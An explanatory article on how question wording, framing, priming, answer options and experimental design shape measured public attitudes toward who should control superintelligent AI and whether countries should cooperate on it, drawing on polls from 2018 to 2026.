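# How survey questions and experiments shape public attitudes toward superintelligent AI and international cooperation

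## What these surveys measure and what counts as a framing effect

Surveys about superintelligent AI measure what the public thinks about machines that would be far more capable than people. Pollsters ask who should control such machines and whether countries should cooperate or compete on them. The answers depend partly on the question's wording, on what respondents have just read or imagined, and on whether they weighed arguments from both sides first. Researchers study these influences by giving different respondents different texts or questions within the same survey. Much of this work is called "framing" research, a term that covers several different things.

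### Superintelligence, control and cooperation

Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in his late-1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, describing an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Later definitions are similar but not identical. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's report on the statement, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), used the looser phrase "vastly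 more capable than humans", which could also describe a system that excels at mathematics and programming but has no social skills.

Pollsters define "superintelligence" in different ways or leave it undefined. Without a definition, respondents rely on their own idea of it, perhaps a better chatbot or a robot from a film, so two people who say they oppose superintelligence may oppose different things.

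A control question is a survey question about which country, company, partnership or international body should own, run or oversee advanced AI. An example is "Who should run the most advanced AI systems: private companies, the US government, a group of allied countries, or an international body?" A cooperation question is about whether countries should make joint rules, treaties or projects on AI instead of competing. An example is "Should the United States agree with other countries on common limits for advanced AI, or should it try to stay ahead of them?" A person's answer to one doesn't determine their answer to the other, since someone may want American companies to own American systems and also want a treaty that limits what any country may build.

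### Four influences on one question

Suppose a researcher asks people, "Do you support or oppose the United States taking part in an advanced AI project that it runs together with other countries?" They answer on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). This is mainly a question about cooperation, although a joint project would also settle part of the issue of control. The researcher could try to shift the answers in four ways, testing each by comparing two groups.

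| Influence | What one group gets | What the other group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | The question as it stands | The same question, about a project "that it does not run alone" |
| Emphasis framing | A paragraph on the harm an AI accident could do to every country, then the question | A paragraph on the risk that a rival builds advanced AI first, then the question |
| Priming | Some questions about how the Covid-19 pandemic affected the respondent's family, then the question | Some questions about television habits, then the question |
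| Structured deliberation | A balanced briefing, an hour of discussion in a small group, then the question | The question alone |

A question wording effect is a change in answers caused by a question's words, answer options or format, rather than by new information about the subject. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from 2005. Support for legalizing assisted dying was 51% when the question described doctors giving terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but 44% when it described doctors assisting them "in committing suicide". Answer options can have an even larger effect. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of respondents chose the economy from a list of five issues as the one that mattered most to their vote, but 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. This gap comes from how the question was asked, since people's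 views of the economy need not have differed between the two versions.

Emphasis framing means stressing one consideration about an issue before asking for an opinion. In the example, the question's wording stays the same, but respondents are first given reason to focus on either a danger that all countries share or a race that one of them could lose. Druckman (2001) notes that opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether people hear of it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. The added consideration can also be part of the question itself. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Pew classifies this as a wording effect, but it is closer to emphasis framing because the longer version raises a cost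 that the shorter one omits. A person who changes their answer after hearing about that cost may be reasoning well.

Priming brings an idea to mind, without arguing for a view, so that it has more influence on a later answer. The questions about the pandemic contain no claim about AI, but a respondent who has just thought about a danger that crossed every border may judge the joint project with that in mind. Earlier questions in a survey can prime respondents by accident. In December 2008, 88% of Pew respondents who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

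The best evidence on how far priming extends comes from a large replication project. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated tests of thirteen psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. One was an order effect from the Cold War: Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they had first considered whether communist countries should admit American ones. The effect appeared again in the replication, which asked the American samples about North Korea instead. Another was the claim that seeing the American flag makes people more conservative. Participants estimated the time of day in four photographs, two of which showed a flag for half of the participants, and then gave their views on issues such as gun control. The flag made no detectable difference among nearly 4,900 Americans. An earlier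 question that bears directly on a later one can evidently shift answers, and is much more likely to do so than a background image.

Structured deliberation is a procedure in which people receive balanced information and arguments, sometimes discuss them in groups, and then give their views. Unlike emphasis framing, it presents the case against the joint project as well as the case for it. If participants' answers change, it is most likely because they have thought about the matter and changed their minds, so this influence is the least like a mere measurement effect. However, participants get facts, arguments, company and time all together, so comparing them with people who got none of these cannot show which of them caused the change.

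### The disease problem and two meanings of framing

Equivalency framing, an older concept from psychology than emphasis framing, means presenting logically equivalent information in different words. In the classic demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of the 152 students, 72% chose A, the certain option.

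Another group of 155 students read the same story with the programs described differently. With Program C, 400 people would die. With Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, the certain option, which was 50 percentage points lower than the share who chose A in the first version. But A and C are the same program, since 400 people die if 200 of 600 are saved, and B and D are also the same. The gamble saves an average of 200 people, one third of 600, which is the same number as the certain option.

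Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by how people value gains and losses. The wording determines whether people count lives saved, starting from everybody dead, or deaths, starting from everybody alive. Each additional life saved feels worth a little less than the one before, so saving 200 for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each additional death likewise adds a little less to the felt loss, so a certain loss of 400 feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, and people gamble to avoid it.

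Researchers dispute whether the two versions are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If so, the certain option is better in the version about lives saved, and the students' choices were sensible. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the versions shrank from 32 points to 16, but with only about 38 people per group, that change could have been chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated his procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a longer reply. On these numbers, the effect does not depend on the ambiguity he pointed to, but his objection shows how hard it is to write two versions that differ only in wording.

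Equivalency framing within a survey question is also a wording effect. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans would not allow speeches against democracy, while only 46% would forbid them, although not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it.

Emphasis framing changes the content of a message, so a paragraph about a shared danger and a paragraph about a race make different points. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, object that this makes studies of emphasis hard to distinguish from studies of persuasion, since the paragraph that moves people more may simply hold the better argument. They want scholars to drop the general word "framing" and say which type they mean. They also separate framing from priming by mechanism. Priming works by accessibility, in which whatever people have just met comes to mind more easily, and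 this should happen to nearly everyone to some degree. Framing in their narrower sense works by applicability, in which the presentation calls up a way of understanding the issue that the person already has, and it should have no effect on people who lack one. A text about shared danger may therefore affect someone who already thinks of AI as a hazard like nuclear weapons, but not someone who thinks of it as office software.

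### Random assignment, treatment effects and d

To show that a text changed people's answers, a researcher has to know how the same people would have answered without it, which nobody can observe directly. In a survey experiment, researchers therefore assign texts at random, so the groups differ in age, politics, education and earlier opinions about AI only by chance, and these differences even out as the groups grow. When Pew Research Center gives each half of a sample a different version of a question, it likewise treats the halves as essentially identical and attributes any significant difference in the answers to the wording. If respondents chose their own text, those who picked the paragraph on AI accidents would probably be more worried to begin with, and the comparison would mix the effect of reading with existing differences between the groups.

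Random sampling determines who takes a survey, and therefore whether its percentages describe the country, while random assignment determines which version each person gets. Volunteers on a website may not represent what Americans think, but randomly assigning them to read one of two texts can still give a sound comparison of the texts. The result might differ for other people, although Klein and colleagues found that the size of an effect depended mostly on which effect they tested and hardly at all on which sample they tested it in. Their samples were mostly Western, and they chose the thirteen effects for convenience as well as interest.

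Suppose now that 400 people answer the question about the joint project. Chance sends 200 of them to a paragraph on AI accidents, and they average 4.9 on the scale from 1 to 7. The other 200 read nothing beforehand and average 4.6. The treatment effect is the difference between the averages:

4.9 − 4.6 = 0.3 points

Whether 0.3 is a lot depends on how widely people differ anyway. The standard deviation measures this: take each answer's distance from its group's average, square the distances, average the squares, and take the square root. Say it comes to 1.5 in both groups. The effect size, d, is the treatment effect divided by the standard deviation:

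d = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2

If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of people who read the paragraph score above the average of those who did not (if the paragraph had no effect, this would be 50%). The two groups still overlap almost entirely. Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare studies with different scales, and Klein and colleagues converted all their results to it. The effect was 1.96 for "allow" versus "forbid", 0.60 for the disease problem (against 1.13 in the original experiment), 0.30 for the question about reporters and 0.03 for the flag.

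The same average effect can come from different patterns of individual change. An effect of 0.3 could mean that 30% of readers moved up by one point and nobody else moved, or that 50% moved up by one point while 20% moved down by one. The measured effect is also an estimate. With 200 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.15 in either direction. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will distinguish a real effect of a given size from chance.

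A poll that gives everyone the same text and question cannot show a framing effect, because it has no second group for comparison. Suppose 80% of respondents support a joint project after reading about the dangers of an arms race. Support might have been 80% without the text, or 85%. The poll is still useful as a measure of opinion under one set of conditions.

Comparing polls from different organizations gives only weak evidence of a framing effect. Gallup once compared its own question about withdrawing troops from Iraq with one by ABC News and the *Washington Post*. A solid majority rejected withdrawal when the question presented it as a way to avoid casualties, while a slight majority accepted it when the question presented it as an orderly plan with a timetable. Gallup attributed the difference to framing, which may well be right, but separate polls can also differ in their dates, samples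 and preceding questions. If one organization had randomly assigned the two questions to halves of a single sample, only the questions themselves or chance could have explained the difference.

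## How wording and answer options change who people say should control advanced AI

In March and April 2025 the American research institute RAND asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust to run advanced AI. The respondents belonged to the American Life Panel, a standing pool of people who answer surveys online, and the researchers weighted the answers so that the sample matched the adult population in age, gender, race, education and income. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, give the wording. The question opened with "As increasingly capable AI systems are developed…" and continued "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents picked one of seven answers, which appeared in random order:

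- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who chose one of the other six options, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. The paper's abstract omits "none of the above" and presents the two partnerships as the public's preferred forms of governance, but that preference holds only among people who named an arrangement. For example, if 25% of a sample answered "none of the above" and 55% of the rest chose a partnership, partnerships would have the support of about 41% of the whole sample (0.55 × 75%).

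Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. This fits part of their analysis, in which people who attached more importance to US leadership in AI were more likely to choose each of the other six answers, even "a foreign government", over "none of the above". That pattern suggests that many who chose "none" had little interest in the subject. But the answer also suited people with definite views that the list did not cover, such as those who favored a nonprofit or a university, or who thought that nobody should run such systems. An earlier question in the survey had mentioned a nonprofit as a possible overseer.

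Adding the public-private and multinational partnership answers together creates a separate problem, because a public-private partnership could consist entirely of American agencies and companies. Choosing it therefore does not endorse international control. The two answers also attracted different people. Each extra point in respondents' rating of the importance of monitoring AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", but with no detectable difference in the odds of choosing a public-private one. Greater concern about Chinese leadership was associated with choosing the US government or private firms.

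### Operating AI and overseeing it

RAND asked who should "manage and operate" AI, but the paper discusses the answers as views on who should oversee it. An operator runs a system and decides who may use it, while an overseer checks the operator and can order it to stop. In nuclear power, a company may run the reactor while a public regulator inspects it, and a person can trust the company to run the reactor without trusting it to do the inspections.

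Sargent and colleagues chose their wording because they thought the public would find it easier to say who should run AI than to judge abstract designs for governing it. That choice is reasonable, but it limits what the answers can show. A respondent who wants American companies to run AI under inspection by an international agency would have to pick "private firms", and would then look in the results like someone who trusts industry to govern itself. Someone who picked "a multinational partnership" may have wanted a joint laboratory, with or without inspectors. And "no oversight necessary" does not answer the question of who should run AI.

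The survey did ask how important it was that the most capable systems be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", and gave the US government and a nonprofit as examples. On a scale up to 10, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10. RAND therefore learned how many people want oversight and whom they trust to run AI, but not whom they would trust to oversee it.

A 2018 survey gives some idea of how much the verb matters. It asked 2,000 Americans how far they trusted various organizations to "develop" AI in the public interest, and how far they trusted organizations to "manage" it. *Appendix C* to the survey report gives the average scores, where a higher number means more trust. Technology companies scored 1.44 for developing AI and 1.33 for managing it. Intergovernmental research organizations such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, scored 1.42 and 1.27. Google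 and Microsoft also scored lower on managing, while Facebook, the least trusted, scored about equally low on both. Most of these gaps are slightly larger than sampling error would explain, but they are small, and the researchers did not design the two questions to test the verbs.

### Answers for people who have no opinion

Many people have never thought about who should control advanced AI. If a question doesn't offer "not sure", they have to skip it or pick an answer they may not believe. The unsure group can be large. Pew Research Center's *What Americans Think About the Global AI Race* reports that in June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead of the United States in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the share naming China to 55%, although nobody's opinion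 has changed.

Excluding "don't know" answers can also remove an apparent difference between populations. In the 2018 survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management, compared with 88% of people in the European Union asked a similar question a year earlier. But 12% of Americans answered "don't know", against 5% of Europeans. Among those who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both places.

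Offering a "not sure" option also affects comparisons over time. The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) is a series of national surveys of US adults by the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 48.9% of the 1,099 respondents to the 2023 supplement called the pace of AI development too fast, 30.0% called it fine, 2.5% called it too slow and 18.6% were not sure. In October 2026, Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% chose "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. That is 15 points higher than the AIMS figure, but the AIMS figure would have been 60% if the survey had left out "not sure" and those respondents had divided like everyone else. Judging how much opinion moved therefore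 requires knowing whether both polls gave people the same way to avoid choosing.

| Question | Share of all respondents | Share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| China is ahead of the US in AI (Pew Research Center, 2026) | 36% | 55% |
| AI is developing too fast (AIMS, 2023) | 49% | 60% |
| AI and robots need careful management (US, 2018) | 82% | 93% |
| AI and robots need careful management (EU, 2017) | 88% | 93% |

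The last column assumes that undecided people would divide in the same way as the others if they had to choose, which may not hold. The main 2023 AIMS survey included a question on whether AI could ever be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. Of the respondents, 38.2% said yes, 38.0% were not sure and 23.8% said never. Another question, on when AI would be sentient, began "If you had to guess, how many years from now". Respondents could enter a number, say that AI was already sentient, or say that it never would be, but they could not answer "not sure". If undecided people had divided like the rest, "never" would have risen to about 38%, but it fell to 10.0%.

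The second question probably made one kind of guess easier than another. By asking how many years it would take, the researchers implied that sentient AI would arrive and encouraged people to answer with a number. Anthis and colleagues warn against comparing the results of the two questions directly, partly because one of them had no "not sure" option. Similarly, if a question about who should control AI dropped "none of the above", the people who would have chosen it would probably not divide among the remaining options in proportion to each option's existing support. They might choose whichever sounded safest or least specific, and few people object to the word "partnership".

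A neutral middle option has much the same effect as "not sure". *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the report on the 2018 survey, shows that 41% of people supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% did not know. A headline could report this as "only 41% support AI" or as "supporters outnumber opponents by nearly two to one".

When people answer on a numerical scale, the share reported as calling something important depends on which scores the researcher counts. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which covers the same respondents as the control question, reports that 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Because 5 is the midpoint, that figure includes people who leaned only slightly towards "important". About 57% answered 8 or more. Pew Research Center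 (2026) found in June 2026 that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called being the AI leader important. These lower figures do not show that Americans had lost interest in the race, because the surveys used different wording and were more than a year apart.

### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Many surveys about AI present a statement and ask whether people agree. The AIMS team offered six answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", followed by "no opinion". The format's weakness is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree to be polite or to finish quickly. Others look first for reasons the statement might be true, and stop when they find one.

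Researchers can estimate acquiescence with a reversed item, a second statement that means the opposite of the first. Suppose that a share *s* of respondents really support a policy, a share *o* really oppose it, and a share *a* agree with anything. The first statement expresses support and the second expresses opposition. Then

agreement with the first = *s* + *a*

agreement with the second = *o* + *a*

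Since *s*, *o* and *a* add up to 100%, the two results add up to 100% + *a*, and the excess over 100% is the estimate of acquiescence.

In the 2023 supplement, 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." When the AIMS team instead asked about opposition to such regulation, 37% agreed. These figures add up to 108%, so *a*, the share who agree with everything, is 8%, which leaves genuine support at 63% and genuine opposition at 29%. Reporting only the first statement would therefore overstate support by about 8 percentage points, but genuine supporters are still a majority. Their lead over opponents is 71 − 37 = 34 points whatever the value of *a*, because *a* is included in both figures and cancels out.

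The 8% estimate is rough. People who disagree with both statements or answer "no opinion" lower the sum, which hides some of the acquiescence. But a person can also sincerely agree with both statements, for example by favoring safety tests that delay new models while opposing a general limit on computing power. People who agree with every statement cannot have been more than about 27% of the sample, because only 26.8% agreed with another item in the supplement, which said that they supported legal rights for robots and AIs.

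Another pair of questions in the same survey tests emphasis framing. The AIMS team copied a question by the polling company YouGov about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, which presented the arguments in favor. They also wrote a version that presented the critics' view. Support for the pause was 69.1% with the arguments in favor and 65.9% with the critics' view. The framing effect was small, if there was one at all, since the survey's margin of error was about 3 points. These questions cannot reveal acquiescence, because "support" meant supporting the pause in both versions, so people inclined to say yes would have raised both figures equally.

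The same caution applies when a survey asks people whether they agree with a statement about control, such as "no single country should have sole control of superintelligence." High agreement is hard to interpret unless some respondents see the opposite statement or everyone has to choose between the two. RAND's question avoids this problem because it offers a list of seven answers instead of a statement to agree with.

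### What people take "AI" to mean

RAND referred to "increasingly capable AI systems", while other surveys use "AI", "superintelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person).

The 2018 survey included an experiment that tested what people understood by such names. The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of four terms, without defining it: artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics. Respondents then saw ten products, all of which use AI or machine learning, and ticked those they thought used the technology named. In the group given "artificial intelligence", 63% ticked virtual assistants such as Siri and 56% ticked driverless cars. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. The term made a statistically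 significant difference for every product except social robots, which people ticked about equally often under all four terms.

Some of this was carelessness, since people who hurried through the survey or took unusually long ticked fewer products. People may also stop calling a technology AI once it becomes ordinary. Either way, many respondents asked about "AI" in 2018 were apparently thinking of talking assistants and robots rather than the software they used every day.

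Changing how people picture the technology does not always change their attitude towards it. In another experiment in the same survey, the researchers randomly varied whether people read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. More than eight in ten agreed overall, and the differences between the versions were too small to distinguish from zero. Careful management is easy to agree to, so the name might have mattered more in a question on which people are more divided.

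Support differed more when the term referred to a more powerful technology. The 2018 respondents also rated their support for developing "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that does nearly all economically useful work better than a typical person. On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower than for "AI", with a margin of error of 0.04. The same people answered both questions, without random assignment, and the questions were about different things. The drop is therefore best read as a reaction to the more powerful technology rather than to its label.

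Undefined terms can produce odd survey results. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, people guessed how many years it would take to create the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence, without being given definitions. Leaving out those who answered "never", the median guess was two years for AGI and five years for each of the others, even though many specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing. Perhaps "general" made people think of the chatbots they already knew. But the median was the same for AI that equals people and AI that far exceeds them, so respondents may simply have had no firm idea of any of the three. If a survey asks who should control "superintelligence" without defining it, some respondents will presumably have in mind a machine about as clever as themselves.

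Describing the technology in the question is one way around this. The AIMS team asked about a ban on AGI "that is smarter than humans", and 62.9% supported it. With that wording, respondents at least know which feature of the technology they are judging, although some might still think of a machine that is smarter only at chess.

Adding a single word can also appear to change answers a great deal. In one survey, 46.2% of respondents agreed that it is wrong to physically damage robots or AIs without their consent. In another, which specified "sentient" robots or AIs, 65.1% agreed. Across ten such statements, agreement was 2.8 to 18.9 points higher when the word was included. But the surveys were conducted a few weeks apart and surrounded the statements with different questions. Even support for a ban on developing sentient AI, which both surveys asked about, differed by 8 points, with 61.5%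 in the main survey and 69.5% in the supplement. The smaller increases could therefore have some other cause, but those of 15 points or more are harder to explain without the added word.

### When the official name changes

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and other documents, apart from statutes (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). For the purposes of the order, the new name covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so a spam filter or translation program that counted as AI could now count as Super Intelligence.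 That meaning may change, because the order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains.

The Census Bureau already uses the new wording in a survey that asks American employers every two weeks whether they use AI. The questionnaire now calls it "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly known as artificial intelligence or AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* compares the results for 19 October to 1 November with the previous round. The share of firms that did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9% and "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%.

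The data do not establish that the new name caused the confusion. The published files do not state when the new wording began, and the Bureau has not explained the change. However, the figures show that a rise in "do not know" answers can reverse a trend. Use of the technology fell slightly among all firms but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% among those that gave a definite answer. An economist following AI adoption would have to decide which trend to believe when the question itself may have changed. The Bureau could test whether the new name caused the confusion by randomly assigning the two names to firms for a few rounds, and could then adjust later results for any difference.

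Pollsters who study superintelligence in the older sense have the opposite problem, because the meaning of their question can change even if they keep the wording the same. A respondent who opposed "superintelligence" in 2025 was probably thinking of a future machine. If the government's usage spreads, a respondent in 2027 may think of the assistant on a federal website. Pollsters could then mistake a fall in opposition for growing acceptance of the future machine.

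So far, only about one in twelve online posts about AI by Republican politicians have used the new term, according to *Washington Post* findings reported by IBTimes UK. But people who follow Trump closely may adopt it sooner than others, in which case the same term would mean different things to his supporters and opponents. Pollsters can guard against this by saying in the question what the machine could do and keeping that description the same from year to year.

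## How the format of a question changes apparent support for international cooperation

Pollsters ask about cooperation on AI in three main formats. An approval question describes a policy, such as a pause or a treaty, and asks whether people support it. A trade-off question asks whether people still want the policy if it might mean giving something up, usually speed or a lead over other countries. A choice between proposals asks people to pick one of two complete plans that differ in several ways. The same person can look like a strong supporter of cooperation in an approval poll and almost indifferent when choosing between plans, without contradicting themselves.

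### Support for a pause

Several recent approval polls have asked Americans about a pause in AI development rather than a treaty. In July and August 2025, the survey company Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". It asked whether they supported or opposed the idea. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favor, 16% against and 17% not sure.

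The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, obtained a similar result in its own survey. Just under two-thirds of US adults (64%, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen) supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A sponsor with a cause can choose wording that favors it, but the polling company Verasight found slightly more support, so there is no sign that the institute's interest inflated the figure.

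Sponsors and their allies also choose which answers to combine. Public Citizen writes that 57% of adults in the institute's survey "reject" the development of expert-level AI under current conditions. That total includes the 17% who think nobody should ever develop it and the 40% who want development halted until it is proven safe and controllable. An AI company could just as accurately describe the 40% as conditional supporters.

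Verasight did not specify which countries would pause. Some respondents may have imagined a worldwide pause, and others a pause by American laboratories while Chinese ones carried on. The 67% who supported a pause therefore did not necessarily support an international agreement, although some probably had one in mind. The Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about international control when it asked who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI. An international option ranked at or near the top for both.

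Support for stopping also depends on what else people can choose. Four polls of American adults illustrate this:

| Poll | What people could choose | Share for a pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause | 64% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Pause, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
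| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, or two other options | 30% |

The London polling firm Public First ran the Politico poll from 13 to 15 September 2026 in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. IRTAFAX's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) says the poll surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of respondents in the United States chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know.

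Both news reports describe the pause option as combining two claims, that AI is already good enough and that further development should therefore stop for now to reduce the risks. Someone who hopes for much better medical AI but fears the current speed would agree with only the second claim. The option to continue included a reason to choose it, the significant benefits that better AI could bring, whereas Verasight's question included no reason to say no. Either difference could have lowered support for a pause in the Politico poll, and so could the larger share of undecided people. Among Americans who gave an opinion, 61% chose a pause.

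Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. It found that 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Earlier the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If a question offers only a pause or carrying on, people who want slower progress have to choose the pause. Adding a "slow down" option lets them choose that instead, which turns a majority for stopping into a minority.

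The four polls were separate, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment would. A drop in public concern is unlikely to explain the lower figures, which come from September 2026, when current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning that AI could kill everyone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, told Politico that the results fit a familiar panic about new technology, in which few people have yet felt its benefits. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. Chilson's objection is to what people base their opinions on, so it would apply to all four polls regardless of their wording.

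### When caution has a price

Pollsters often test how firmly people hold a view by including a drawback in the question. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes and 9% said no. Gallup also found that Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and security even if that meant slower development.

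These results are weaker evidence of commitment to safety standards than they appear, because a trade-off question tests commitment only if respondents would rather avoid what they are asked to accept. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow development anyway, and most of them presumably saw slower development as part of the appeal of safety standards.

Americans plausibly see losing ground to other countries as a drawback of slowing AI development. Gallup found that 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85% thought that global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which registered voters had to choose between a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States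 and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten preferred the careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement.

Each of those answers paired a speed of development with a reason for it. Voters had no suitable option if they wanted fast progress for the sake of new medicines and did not care about China, or if they thought careful development was the best way to stay ahead. Voters who chose caution were not told that it would put the United States behind, so choosing it did not mean accepting second place.

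The Politico poll stated that consequence, asking whether people would let their country fall behind others in AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach. Digi24 reports that majorities in several countries would, including 53% in both Canada and Britain. Among Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, almost half said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. The Canadian and British majorities are much smaller than Fox's eight in ten, as one would expect if people took falling behind seriously, but the polls sampled different populations.

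Even so, a question about falling behind concerns restraint by one country, while an AI treaty is meant to bind its rivals too, so that no country has to fall behind. A person could refuse to let the United States fall behind and still support a treaty that slows everyone down, so the 53% may understate support for an agreement that other countries would keep. It may also overstate that support, since some people who accept falling behind would not want foreign governments to have a say in their country's rules.

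A later Fox News poll, conducted from 15 to 18 May 2026, asked voters directly whether the United States should regulate AI by coordinating with other countries or by acting independently. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports that 51% favored coordination and 49% preferred independence. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Voters aged 65 and over favored coordination by 54% to 45%, while those under 30 split almost evenly.

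Voters polled by the same broadcaster backed caution by four to one in December but split evenly over international coordination in May. The alternative to caution was a race with China, whereas the alternative to coordination was the United States making its own regulations, which a cautious person could easily prefer. Wanting AI to be safe and wanting countries to regulate it together are separate opinions, and a question about an "international safety treaty" would measure both at once.

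### Choosing between whole proposals

A conjoint experiment separates such opinions by varying the features of a proposal at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every proposal for regulating AI had three features, each with two possible values:

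- its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules
- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level

That makes eight possible proposals. Respondents saw two side by side, picked the one they preferred, and rated each on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did this for nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A short text before each topic described benefits and risks. In total, respondents judged 256,302 proposals.

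Because a computer drew the features at random, international proposals were as likely as national ones to favor safety or to put governments in charge. If people picked international proposals more often, the reason must have been the international level or chance. Respondents picked the proposal on the left 55.8% of the time, but this didn't favor international proposals, because the order was random and they appeared equally often on both sides.

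The main result for each feature is a marginal mean, the share of proposals with that feature that people chose:

marginal mean (international) = international proposals chosen / international proposals shown

A feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose. If respondents saw 1,000 international proposals and chose 515, the marginal mean would be 51.5%. This averages over the proposals' other features, so it includes international rules for safety and for innovation, by governments and by firms. Respondents who ignored the level of regulation would, in the long run, choose proposals at each level 50% of the time.

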